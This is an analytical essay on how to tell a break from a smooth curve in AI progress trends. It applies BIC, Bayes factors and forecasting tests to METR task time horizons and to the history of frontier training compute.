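*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the Stan reanalysis of METR's results, found that exponential, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends fit equally well. A simple calculation shows why a break is just as hard to distinguish from a bend.

Take a window that extends w years on either side of a kink, where the slope changes by c doublings a year. The kinked trend is the sum of a straight line and a V shape, (c/2) × |t|, with t measured from the kink. A quadratic can match the straight line perfectly, so only the V matters. The parabola closest to |t| across the window is

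w × (3/16 + 15/16 × (t/w)²)

and its mean squared distance from |t| is w²/192. Taking the square root and multiplying by c/2 gives a typical gap (root mean square) of

0.036 × c × w

If the doubling time falls from about 7 months to 3.5, the slope rises by 1.7 doublings a year. In a four-year window, w is 2 and the typical gap is 0.12 doublings, or about 9%. The table compares the two trends, in doublings relative to the level at the kink.

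| Years from the kink | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked line | −3.40 | −1.70 | 0.00 | 3.40 | 6.80 |
| Closest quadratic | −3.19 | −1.83 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 7.01 |
| Quadratic relative to the kinked line | +16% | −9% | +25% | −9% | +16% |

The quantity grows by a factor of more than 1,000 over these four years, yet the two trends never differ by more than 25%. METR says the error bars on its horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If those are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, four times the typical gap between the trends.

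### How many models it would take

If the kinked line is the true trend and the noise is normal and independent, each reading adds on average

gap² / (2 × noise²)

to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. With a gap of 0.12 and noise of 0.5, that is about 0.03 per model. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 from even odds takes a total of ln 20, or about 3, so an analyst would need about 100 evenly spaced models. With noise of 0.25, each model is worth four times as much and about 25 would be enough.

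TH1.1 had 11 record-setting models when METR released it. Eleven models spread evenly over the four-year window would give expected odds of only 1.4 to 1 with the larger noise and 3.8 to 1 with the smaller. But the actual models cover only about 2.7 years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The shorter window narrows the gap between the trends, and the expected odds fall to about 1.2 to 1 and 1.8 to 1. METR has added more models since, but far fewer than 100.

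In some ways, the calculation understates how hard it is to tell the two trends apart. It assumes that the noise level is known and compares the true kinked line with the single closest quadratic. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both trends, and the kinked line has an extra unknown, the break date. The figure of 20 to 1 is also only an average on the logarithmic scale. With 100 models and noise of 0.5, the odds would exceed 20 to 1 about half the time, and the data would favour the quadratic about one time in nine.

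In another way the example is harsh, because a kink in the exact middle of the window is unusually easy for a quadratic to imitate. If the kink were eight months from the middle, the analyst would need only about 53 models with noise of 0.5. Kinks very close to the edge are again hard to tell from a smooth curve. One five months from either end would take about 200 models, which makes a recent break difficult to confirm.

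Waiting for new models helps more than finding extra models from the same period. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the window, so the evidence from each model grows with the square of that length, and a longer window also contains more models. At about four record-setting models a year, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take a window of about seven years centred on the kink if the noise is 0.5, or four and a half years if it is 0.25.

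The smaller noise figure may be more accurate for time horizons, because Kwa and colleagues found that different models' errors are highly correlated. An error that shifts every reading equally does not affect the choice between a kink and a bend.

However, shared errors that affect only part of the range can create or hide a bend. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If it overestimated the times for long tasks, the newest models' horizons would be too long and progress would seem to accelerate. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong. The published data are not enough to check this.

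These errors could easily be larger than the gap between a kink and a quadratic. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might reduce the latest horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Other reasonable success curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. In one test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. That drop is 0.4 doublings, more than three times the typical gap between a kink and a quadratic. Adding more models would not average such errors away, because METR tests every model on the same tasks and fits the same kind of curve.

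## How the two kinds of model are scored

An extra break never worsens the best fit to past data, so any useful score has to correct for the added parameters. Several analyses of training compute and time horizons use the BIC, which does this with a simple formula. The marginal likelihood is harder to compute but handles an unknown break date better.

### The BIC as approximate odds

*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives the formula as

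BIC = −2 × ln L + k × ln n

L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is the number of parameters the analyst estimates, and n is the number of readings. Each extra parameter adds ln n to the total, and the model with the lowest total scores best.

With normal noise of unknown size, the first term equals n × ln(S/n) plus a constant, where S is again the sum of squared errors. A straight line has three parameters (its starting level, its slope and the size of the noise), and a log-quadratic curve has four. A kinked line has five, because it adds a change of slope and a date. With 20 readings, each parameter adds a penalty of about 3 points, so the kinked line's penalty is about 6 points larger than the straight line's and 3 larger than the quadratic's. To match the straight line's score, the kinked line has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 26% with 20 readings, or 35%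 with 11.

A difference in BIC translates into odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, explain that half the difference in BIC roughly equals the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. They suggest these descriptions:

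| Difference in BIC | Approximate Bayes factor | Evidence for the model with the lower BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | Barely worth mentioning |
| 2 to 6 | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 6 to 10 | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 10 | Over 150 | Very strong |

These odds are rough. The formula leaves out the analyst's prior, so some error remains even in very large samples. The formula works best when the prior contains about as much information as a single reading. Small samples add to the error. For the approximation from which the BIC derives, Kass and Raftery consider fewer than five readings per parameter worrying and more than 20 usually enough. A kinked line has five parameters, so these thresholds are 25 and 100 readings, while the original TH1.1 data has only 11 record-setting models.

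The analyst also has to count n correctly. If someone interpolates 20 readings into 900 daily values and sets n to 900, the 26% improvement that only tied the scores at n = 20 puts the kinked line about 256 points ahead, even though interpolation adds no information. Epoch AI runs this risk when it applies the BIC to the daily versions of its data, but it bases its final ranking of the curves on forecasts.

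### Davies's problem

The usual derivation of the BIC assumes that the likelihood has a smooth peak, which narrows in every direction as readings accumulate. A break date, τ, violates this assumption. If the slope never changes, c is zero and the term c × max(0, t − τ) disappears for every τ. Every date then fits equally well, so the likelihood is flat along τ.

Statisticians call this Davies's problem, after Robert Davies, who published on it in 1977 and 1987. In *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (2002), he extended his results to linear models with an unknown noise level, the usual situation with AI trends.

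Redefining the parameters does not help. If an analyst describes "no break" as a break at the end of the record, the date always has a meaning, but *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) points out that the size of the change then becomes meaningless.

Even when there is a real break, the peak is not smooth, for the same reasons that samplers struggle with break dates. Siegmund concludes in *Model Selection in Change-Point Like Problems via a Modified Bayes Information Criterion* that the BIC's assumptions do not apply to such models.

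In practice, the BIC treats the break date as one ordinary parameter, even though searching many dates gives the model many chances to fit noise. Kim and Kim (2015), in *Consistent model selection in segmented line regression*, note that the ordinary BIC tended to find too many breaks in some empirical studies, and propose a stronger penalty.

The BIC has some theoretical support. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) gives a proof that the BIC finds the right number of jumps between flat levels, given enough readings and an upper limit on the number of breaks. The paper calls such results a "basic minimum standard" for a method, and they offer little reassurance about a kink in a record of 11 or 20 readings.

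### What an unknown date costs

The marginal likelihood avoids the problem by summing out the date instead of picking the best one. For a model with one break, it is

P(data | break) = sum over all dates τ of P(τ) × P(data | break at τ)

P(τ) is the prior probability of each date, and the second factor averages over the other unknowns in the same way.

Suppose there are 60 candidate months with equal prior probability, and the slope change is already averaged out. In six of the months, a break makes the readings 50 times as likely as a straight line does. The other 54 months fit so badly that they add almost nothing. The Bayes factor is then

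6/60 × 50 = 5

The six good months hold only a tenth of the prior probability, so not knowing the date in advance weakens the evidence for a break by a factor of 10. If the prior odds were 4 to 1 against a break, the posterior odds are 5 to 4 in favour, a probability of about 56%.

This penalty depends on how precisely the readings date the break. It would be a factor of 60 if only one month fitted well, and a factor of 2 if 30 months did. The BIC always penalizes one parameter by a factor of the square root of n. With 20 readings that is about 4.5, less than half the true penalty in this example.

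The result also depends on the prior for the date of the break. If the analyst had independent reasons to expect a break within a particular 12-month period, and all six good months fell inside it, the penalty would drop to a factor of 2. The Bayes factor would then be 25, and the posterior odds would be about 6 to 1 in favour of a break.

This sum is quick to compute for one break, so there is little need for the BIC's approximation. *Exact posterior distributions over the segmentation space and model selection* (2010) extends exact sums to several breaks by calculating the marginal likelihood of each segment separately and combining the results.

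Bayes factors can also compare a kink with a smooth curve, even though neither model is a special case of the other. Kass and Raftery give the example of Raftery's analysis of how often ozone in Houston exceeded a high threshold between 1974 and 1986. The data favoured no change over a gradual decrease by 50 to 1, and an abrupt decrease over no change by 2.75 to 1. They therefore favoured an abrupt decrease over a gradual one by about 135 to 1, although there was hardly any evidence of a decrease at all. A comparison of AI trends should likewise include a straight line, not only a kink and a curve.

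Later analysis suggested that a change in monitoring instruments during the period could have caused the apparent drop in ozone. A new set of benchmark tasks could similarly produce a break in an AI trend.

### Testing a break chosen by eye

If the analyst in the 60-month example first looks at the chart, notices a bend around the six good months, and compares only breaks in those months with a straight line, the Bayes factor is 50 instead of 5. With the same prior odds, the probability of a break rises from 56% to 93%. The analyst has used the readings twice, once to rule out the other 54 months and again to test the remaining six.

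Conventional significance tests have the same weakness. The Chow test for a break assumes the analyst knew the date beforehand. Ball, Schimmelpfennig and Wang, in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*, warn that if the analyst instead picks the date by looking at the data, such a test can indicate a break where none exists.

Hansen's (2012) lecture on US economic growth, *Structural Breaks*, shows how much searching for a break date can affect the p-value, which is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as high if there were no break. Hansen searched quarterly GDP data from 1960 to 2011 for a change in any of seven coefficients of a forecasting model. The test statistic was highest in late 1980, at 27. The standard calculation would give a p-value of about 0.0003 if he had fixed that date in advance. Because he searched many dates, the p-value should instead be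 based on how the highest statistic behaves when there is no break, which Andrews (1993) worked out in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. This gives a p-value of 0.008, more than 20 times as high.

The "segmented" package that Epoch AI used can make this correction automatically, with a test based on Davies's work. According to R Documentation's *davies.test*, the program tests a series of equally spaced dates, takes the lowest p-value, and adjusts it to account for testing many dates. The linear-model version works even for small samples.

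No formula can correct for searches that the analyst doesn't report. Someone who looks at five measures of progress and tests only the one with the clearest bend overstates the evidence for a break, even with a proper penalty for choosing its date.

### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap is one way to check whether a break depends on a few unusual readings. From a record of 20 readings, the analyst draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits both models. This is repeated perhaps a thousand times. If the break depends on one or two AI models, it will vanish from many of the resamples. The spread of the best-fitting dates also roughly shows how uncertain the date is. Dropping a random fifth of the readings each time serves a similar purpose.

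A break that appears in 95% of resamples does not have a 95% probability of being real. If chance errors created a bend in the original record, most resamples will contain the same errors. Resampling the AI models also would not remove errors that affect all the long tasks in METR's set.

To find out how often chance alone produces such a break, the analyst has to fit a straight line to the real record, use it to generate many artificial records without a break but with the same release dates and noise level, and repeat the whole search for a break on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial records in which the best break scores at least as well as the best break in the real record.

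Hansen used a version of this method on the GDP data, and the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106, so data without a break would produce a result this strong more than one time in ten. He warns that the usual test finds far too many breaks in small samples, and his data covered about 200 quarters, many more readings than any series of frontier AI models has. A sharp fall in the volatility of growth around 1983, in the same data, still easily passed the test.

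### Predicting later readings from earlier ones

The other safeguard is to fit each model to readings up to a cutoff date and see how well it predicts the later ones. The analyst then moves the cutoff forward by one reading and repeats the test. Parameters that fit noise tend to make the predictions worse, so the score needs no separate penalty for extra parameters. Epoch AI used this kind of test to compare trends in AI capabilities.

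The marginal likelihood is a kind of forward test. Kass and Raftery show that its logarithm is a sum of scores, one per reading, each the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that reading given the earlier ones. This rewards a model for suitably uncertain forecasts. Other forward tests often measure only the error of a single best forecast, so a changepoint model gets no credit for allowing for a future break.

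Such tests can also be unfair to a correct changepoint model just after a break. Take the earlier kink, where the slope rises by 1.7 doublings a year, with four readings a year and noise of 0.5 doublings. Even if the analyst knows the break date and the old trend exactly, the first estimates of the new slope are poor:

| Readings after the break | Typical error in the new slope (doublings a year) |
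|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 |

After one reading, the typical error is 2.0, compared with 1.7 from ignoring the break, so the model without a break gives better forecasts on average even though it is wrong. A quadratic curve may also do better at first, because its curvature depends on the whole record and the latest reading affects it less.

A break has to be larger to be worth modelling when its date is unknown. *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting* (Boot and Pick, 2017) compares forecasts based only on data after a break with forecasts that ignore the break and use all the data. The break has to exceed one standard deviation of the forecast to be worth modelling if its date is known, and the threshold can rise to three standard deviations if it isn't. In the example above, a threshold of three would mean waiting for the third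 reading, nine months after the break.

A real break can therefore fail a forecasting test. In a large collection of US economic series, Boot and Pick found that breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times less common than a standard break test indicated. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) also shows that including some data from before a break can improve forecasts, because the gain in precision can outweigh the bias.

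Large breaks are easier to handle. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) found in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that one or two readings can be enough to estimate a new trend. In their simulations, the first reading after a break revealed it more than 90% of the time if the slope change per reading was at least four times the noise. In the AI example, the change is only 0.85 times the noise, so no reading would be expected to differ from the old trend by four times the noise until the fifth, 15 months after the break. Castle and colleagues also had 80 readings to estimate the old trend. Even after a large surprise, they recommend waiting for a second reading if possible, because the first could be an outlier or a one-off jump.

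The first cutoff therefore affects the result. If testing starts just before a break, many of the forecasts come from the period when a changepoint model is weakest. Epoch AI's first cutoffs were January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI and September 2024 for an index of mathematics benchmarks, all close to the suspected break. Reporting the errors separately for each cutoff would show whether a changepoint model does badly throughout or only until it has enough readings to estimate the new slope.

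## Training compute: faster growth after 2010, then slowdowns

Of the three measures, training compute offers the best chance of finding a break, because its record goes back to the 1950s and covers hundreds of systems. Growth clearly sped up around 2010, but for the largest systems it slowed around 2018.

### OpenAI's two eras

Amodei and Hernandez found the 3.4-month doubling time in an analysis that OpenAI published in 2018. They estimated the training compute of about 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which amounts to about 18 doublings in five years.

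Many papers don't report the number of operations, so the researchers estimated it in two ways. For AlexNet, they multiplied the operations needed to process one image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset, which gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They also multiplied the training time by the speed of the two graphics processors, assuming they ran at a third of their maximum speed, and got about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. An error of that size is at most 1.6 doublings, which matters little across a rise of 18 doublings.

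In 2019, OpenAI added systems from 1959 to 2012 to its analysis of training compute. Compute in those years doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip. In changepoint terms, the slope rose from 0.5 to 3.5 doublings a year after 2012. The estimates for the older systems are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but that error is far too small to explain the change.

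The date of the break is less certain. The original series began in 2012 and the addition covered earlier years, so the break falls exactly where the two sets of systems meet.

### The 2010 break

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger set of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example through more than 1,000 citations. The researchers chose systems from 2020 onwards subjectively, because these had had little time to collect citations.

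After removing a few systems with unusually low compute, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute in each period. To estimate the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between 0.5 and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates.

Their main result is a doubling time of 21.3 months before 2010 and 5.7 months afterwards, leaving out the very largest recent systems. In yearly terms, growth rose from about 1.5x to 4.3x. With all the large systems included, the results are almost the same, and they barely depend on whether the second period starts in 2010 or 2012:

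| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 |

The intervals before and after the break are far apart, so there is little doubt that the pace changed. Sevilla and colleagues based the 2010 date on the history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rather than estimating it. Deep learning's start is usually dated to AlexNet in 2012, but they argue that researchers were already training large models on graphics processors by 2010, that a few deep networks had achieved highly competitive results by then, and that speech recognition researchers came to accept deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

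This is a reasonable way to choose a date because the reasons come from outside the chart, although the choice was made after OpenAI had published a chart with a bend in 2012. But choosing the date this way means that the intervals in the table leave out any uncertainty about it. Since 2010 and 2012 give nearly the same slopes, a Bayesian changepoint model would probably have spread the probability of the break over several years.

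Sevilla and colleagues saw no discontinuity at the transition, which suggests that the growth rate changed without a jump in compute. The point where their fitted lines cross gives a rough date for the change. The line for 1952–2009 ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the line for all systems from 2010 starts at about 10¹⁵, which is 2.3 doublings higher. The later line is steeper by about 1.6 doublings a year, so the two would cross about a year and a half earlier, in 2008. Excluding the largest systems moves the crossing to 2009. These dates are approximate because the published levels are rounded to one digit, but they are close to the one that Sevilla and colleagues chose.

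The early record also has only 19 systems over 58 years, about one every three years, so growth could have changed gradually during that period without anyone being able to tell.

### A jump in 2015, or two kinds of system

Sevilla and colleagues describe a second change in late 2015, when companies began to train some systems, starting with an early version of AlphaGo, with 10 to 100 times as much compute as systems on the existing trend. The compute used to train these large-scale systems then doubled about every 10 months. Compute for other systems kept growing at about the same rate as before, doubling every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards.

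For the largest systems, this hundredfold rise is a jump of 6.6 doublings, which puts them more than three years ahead of a trend that doubles every 5.7 months. The jump is unusual because it was limited to a minority of systems, whose compute grew more slowly afterwards. On the fitted lines, large-scale systems used over 1,000 times as much compute as other systems in 2016 but only about 30 times as much by early 2022.

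The evidence for two separate trends is fairly weak. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Using two lower thresholds raised the doubling time only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. However, any rule that selects systems for being unusually large will produce a group that lies above the rest. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, describes the division into three eras as one of the paper's more speculative contributions.

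The jump could explain OpenAI's much faster growth rate, because a jump near the end of a short record makes a fitted straight line steeper. Suppose compute doubles every six months throughout a five-year record, but also jumps by a factor of 100 two years before the end. If the systems are evenly spaced, the best-fitting line has a slope of 3.9 doublings a year (one about every 3.1 months), roughly twice the underlying rate of two a year.

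Sevilla and colleagues found that over the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero (a game-playing program from December 2017), training compute for the 31 systems in their data doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure of 3.4. From AlphaZero to early 2022, it doubled every 4.5 months.

One interpretation is that a single trend slowed slightly at the end of 2017. But the intervals for the two periods overlap almost completely, and the lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, as if compute had suddenly fallen by a factor of 20. This gap is also why the doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than for either part. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the interpretation that OpenAI's line mixed two trends. They argue that this better predicts what happened after 2017, and that a sharp increase in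 funding explains the largest systems.

### Reports of a slowdown

In 2018, OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would end soon. Three years later, Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of perhaps $200 million to $1.5 billion.

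Lyzhov compared only record-holders, so the result depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, the record-holder from 2017. Lohn and Musser also concluded in *AI and Compute* (2022) that growth at OpenAI's rate could not last long.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, tested for a slowdown by fitting a straight line and a kinked line to every system in Epoch AI's data that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. The kinked line, with slower growth in its second part, had a BIC 32 points lower, which is very strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. Lohn added that growth across all systems, not just the largest, might have been smoother, but that this is hard to test without a representative sample.

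### Four trends compared

The most thorough comparison, published by Epoch AI in 2024, used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, more than three times as many as the 2022 paper had for the years after 2010. Epoch AI fitted a simple exponential, a kink, a jump that also allowed the growth rate to change, and a hyperbolic curve. For the kink and the jump, it chose the date with the lowest BIC among those that left at least ten AI models on each side.

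The table shows how each BIC differs from that of the simple exponential. Negative numbers mean a better score.

| | All notable models | Ten largest at any time | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | Ten largest language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | +6.2 | −37.9 | −20.9 | −14.9 |
| Jump | +9.5 | −44.2 | −19.2 | −15.5 |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | +36.7 | +39.1 | +18.7 |

For all notable models, the simple exponential scores best, with growth of 4.1x a year, but its lead is small and unstable. The hyperbolic curve scored better than the exponential in 24% of the bootstrap resamples, and the kink in 42%. The best date for a kink was December 2018, with faster growth afterwards, but across the resamples it could be anywhere from late 2013 to late 2023. All four trends had nearly identical errors when Epoch AI fitted them to nine tenths of the models and predicted the rest.

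Most of the kinked line's 6.2-point BIC deficit against the exponential comes from how its parameters were counted. Epoch AI's p-values match its BIC differences only if the calculation penalised the kinked line for three extra parameters, but a kink adds only a change of slope and a date. With two penalties, the kinked line would be 0.4 points behind the exponential and slightly ahead of the hyperbolic curve. A third penalty is defensible, since the ordinary BIC penalises the search for a date too lightly. But if the ranking depends on that one penalty, the models are nearly tied.

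The results are much clearer for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines here as those among the 10 largest by training compute at release. These models lie closer to their trend, so a change is easier to see. A kink beats the exponential by 38 points and a jump does even better, in every resample. Defining the frontier as the top 5 or the top 20 leads to the same conclusion. The kink, which Epoch AI dates to January 2018, is a slowdown to 3.3x a year.

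A hyperbolic curve can be almost straight, so it should never score worse than a straight line by much more than the penalty for its extra parameter, which is about 5 points here. The hyperbolic curve's deficit was 37 points, so Epoch AI's formula or fitting routine must have kept it from getting that close to a straight line. This deficit is therefore evidence against strongly curved hyperbolas, but not against every curve that steepens.

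Epoch AI also did not fit any smoothly flattening curve, such as a log-quadratic curve with a negative q. The comparison is good evidence that frontier growth slowed, but the slowdown could have been gradual.

### The effect of two AlphaGo systems

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other 2017 systems that they make growth look faster before that year and slower after it. When Epoch AI removed them, the kink model's advantage over the exponential model fell from 38 points to 21, and the growth rate after the kink rose from 3.3x to 4.2x a year. The kink model also became slightly better than the jump model. The kink's date stayed at January 2018, with a range from October 2016 to August 2019.

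A lead of 21 points is still very strong evidence by the usual scale, but the kink barely improves predictions. Its average squared error on models left out of the fit was 0.51, compared with 0.53 for the straight line. For Google DeepMind's top models alone, adding a jump improved the BIC by 34 points but made predictions worse, so Epoch AI kept the simple exponential.

Newer data give another reason to prefer the version without the two systems. According to the 2022 paper, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as Lyzhov's record-holder, AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's more recent table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less. Most of the compute for these systems went into simulating games, so a change in what Epoch AI counts might explain the difference.

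With the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero was not a record, and the largest system before 2018 is GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016. The table shows the average growth between four landmark systems, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling time since previous system | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | | |
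| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 months | 11x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.9 months | 2.9x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 months | 4.2x |

The rapid growth that OpenAI reported was real until about 2016, even without AlphaGo Zero. Growth then slowed, though less than Lyzhov thought. GNMT's compute is uncertain because OpenAI's estimate included a guessed factor of about 32. But replacing GNMT with AlphaGo Lee, from January 2016, makes little difference, giving doubling times of 3.3 months before the slowdown and 7.1 months after it.

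The revised data give less support to the idea of a sudden jump in late 2015. The table of notable models lists the first AlphaGo system, from October 2015, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but a language model from December 2014 had already used 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Different models, opposite changes

Among models released before June 2020, Epoch AI also found that training compute grew by 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Over the whole period to May 2024, the rates were 4.1x and 5.3x. Growth therefore sped up a little for the typical notable model and slowed at the frontier. An analyst could report an acceleration or a deceleration from the same database, depending on which models they include.

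The choice of growth rate also affects forecasts. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster extrapolating from GPT-3 at the 3.2x rate would have underestimated the largest model's compute by a factor of about 2.6, while one using 6.9x would have overestimated it by a factor of more than three. Epoch AI's recommended rate of 4x to 5x comes close, but partly because Epoch AI chose it after seeing GPT-4.

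Growth in training compute also slowed for language models. Among the ten largest at any time, compute grew by about 10x a year overall from June 2017, when the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) was invented. A trend that slows to 5.0x a year in June 2020 fits better than a constant growth rate, but the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in each direction.

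The slowdown in 2020 may only reflect language models catching up with the largest systems in other fields, rather than a change in AI development as a whole. Language models started out much smaller, so they could grow faster than the overall frontier until they reached it, at about the time of GPT-3. After that, the largest language models were the frontier and could grow only as fast as it did.

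Across all notable language models, and not just the largest ones, the simple exponential scored best, at 9.5x a year.

### Could one smooth curve fit the whole record?

If growth has been speeding up smoothly since the 1950s, it should have kept speeding up after 2010, by an amount that depends on the curve. One way to estimate that amount is to choose a curve that matches the growth rates Sevilla and colleagues measured, at the middle of each period. The curve must then give 0.56 doublings a year in 1981 and 2.1 in 2016.

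A log-quadratic curve fails immediately, because running it backwards from 1981 implies that compute was shrinking until about 1968. The other two curves from the earlier comparison imply these yearly growth rates:

| | 2010 | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink around 2010 | 4.3x | 4.3x | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| Double-exponential | 3.2x | 4.8x | 6.2x | 8.4x |
| Hyperbolic | 2.7x | 5.6x | 16x | about 830x |

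The hyperbolic curve would reach infinity in 2028, and compute is growing far more slowly than that curve implies. The double-exponential curve is more plausible, but it implies average growth of about 5.9x a year between 2018 and May 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models in that period, excluding the AlphaGo systems, is 4.2x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. The double-exponential curve also implies that growth speeds up over time, but frontier growth was faster before 2018.

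The case against a smooth curve is weaker for notable models in general. Epoch AI found that their training compute grew 4.4x a year between February 2022 and May 2024, but the interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, which easily includes the double-exponential curve's growth rate.

Epoch AI writes that it cannot rule out an acceleration since 2010, and that the marked difference in growth before and after 2010 suggests growth could be accelerating smoothly over the long run. Neither Epoch AI's comparison nor the 2022 paper fitted a smooth curve to the whole record from the 1950s onwards, so no one has tested smooth acceleration directly on their data.

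Frontier training compute is hard to fit with any curve that only steepens. A piecewise-exponential model can fit it, but only with at least two breaks, a speedup around 2010 and a slowdown around 2018. Stacked S-curves, which can steepen and then flatten, might fit equally well without any sudden change.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Growth since then has been close to the 4x to 5x a year that Epoch AI recommended in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4x to 6x), a doubling time of 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds, a regression on 428 systems from 2010 to September 2025 gives 4.7x a year (interval: 4.3x to 5.2x). That is slightly above the 4.1x that Epoch AI found in 2024, but the intervals overlap.

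The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlexNet, the largest run by July 2025 would have used more than 30,000 times as much as Grok 4.

At 5x a year, the record should have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total. No run of that size is known, which could mean that growth has slowed or that companies have not disclosed their largest runs. The hardware seems to be arriving, since *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a data centre planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

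The same post estimates that the raw computing power of frontier training systems is rising by 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become longer by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplying either hardware growth rate by 1.4 gives 4.6x to 5x a year, in line with the trend in training compute.

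Longer training runs can add to compute growth only until they become uneconomic, which Epoch AI expects to happen at about nine months. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027 on current trends. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts slower growth, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors will want to see returns from one project before they pay for the next.

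Growth in AI chip sales has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew by about 6x in 2023, but has grown by only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. These sales cover the whole industry, and a single developer's computing power can grow faster if it takes a larger share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising by 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x. That spending also pays for running models, so it is only an indirect guide to the size of the next training run.

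## Task time horizons: faster doubling from 2024

Growth in frontier training compute has not clearly sped up since 2018, but time horizons have grown faster since about 2024. METR had little evidence for this faster growth at first. The evidence is now much stronger, although some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes in how METR measures horizons.

### The first hint

Kwa and colleagues reported their seven-month doubling time in March 2025 and added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". They had tested 13 models. Five of these, from GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, came out before 2024, so the evidence for a faster rate came from at most eight models, released within about 14 months.

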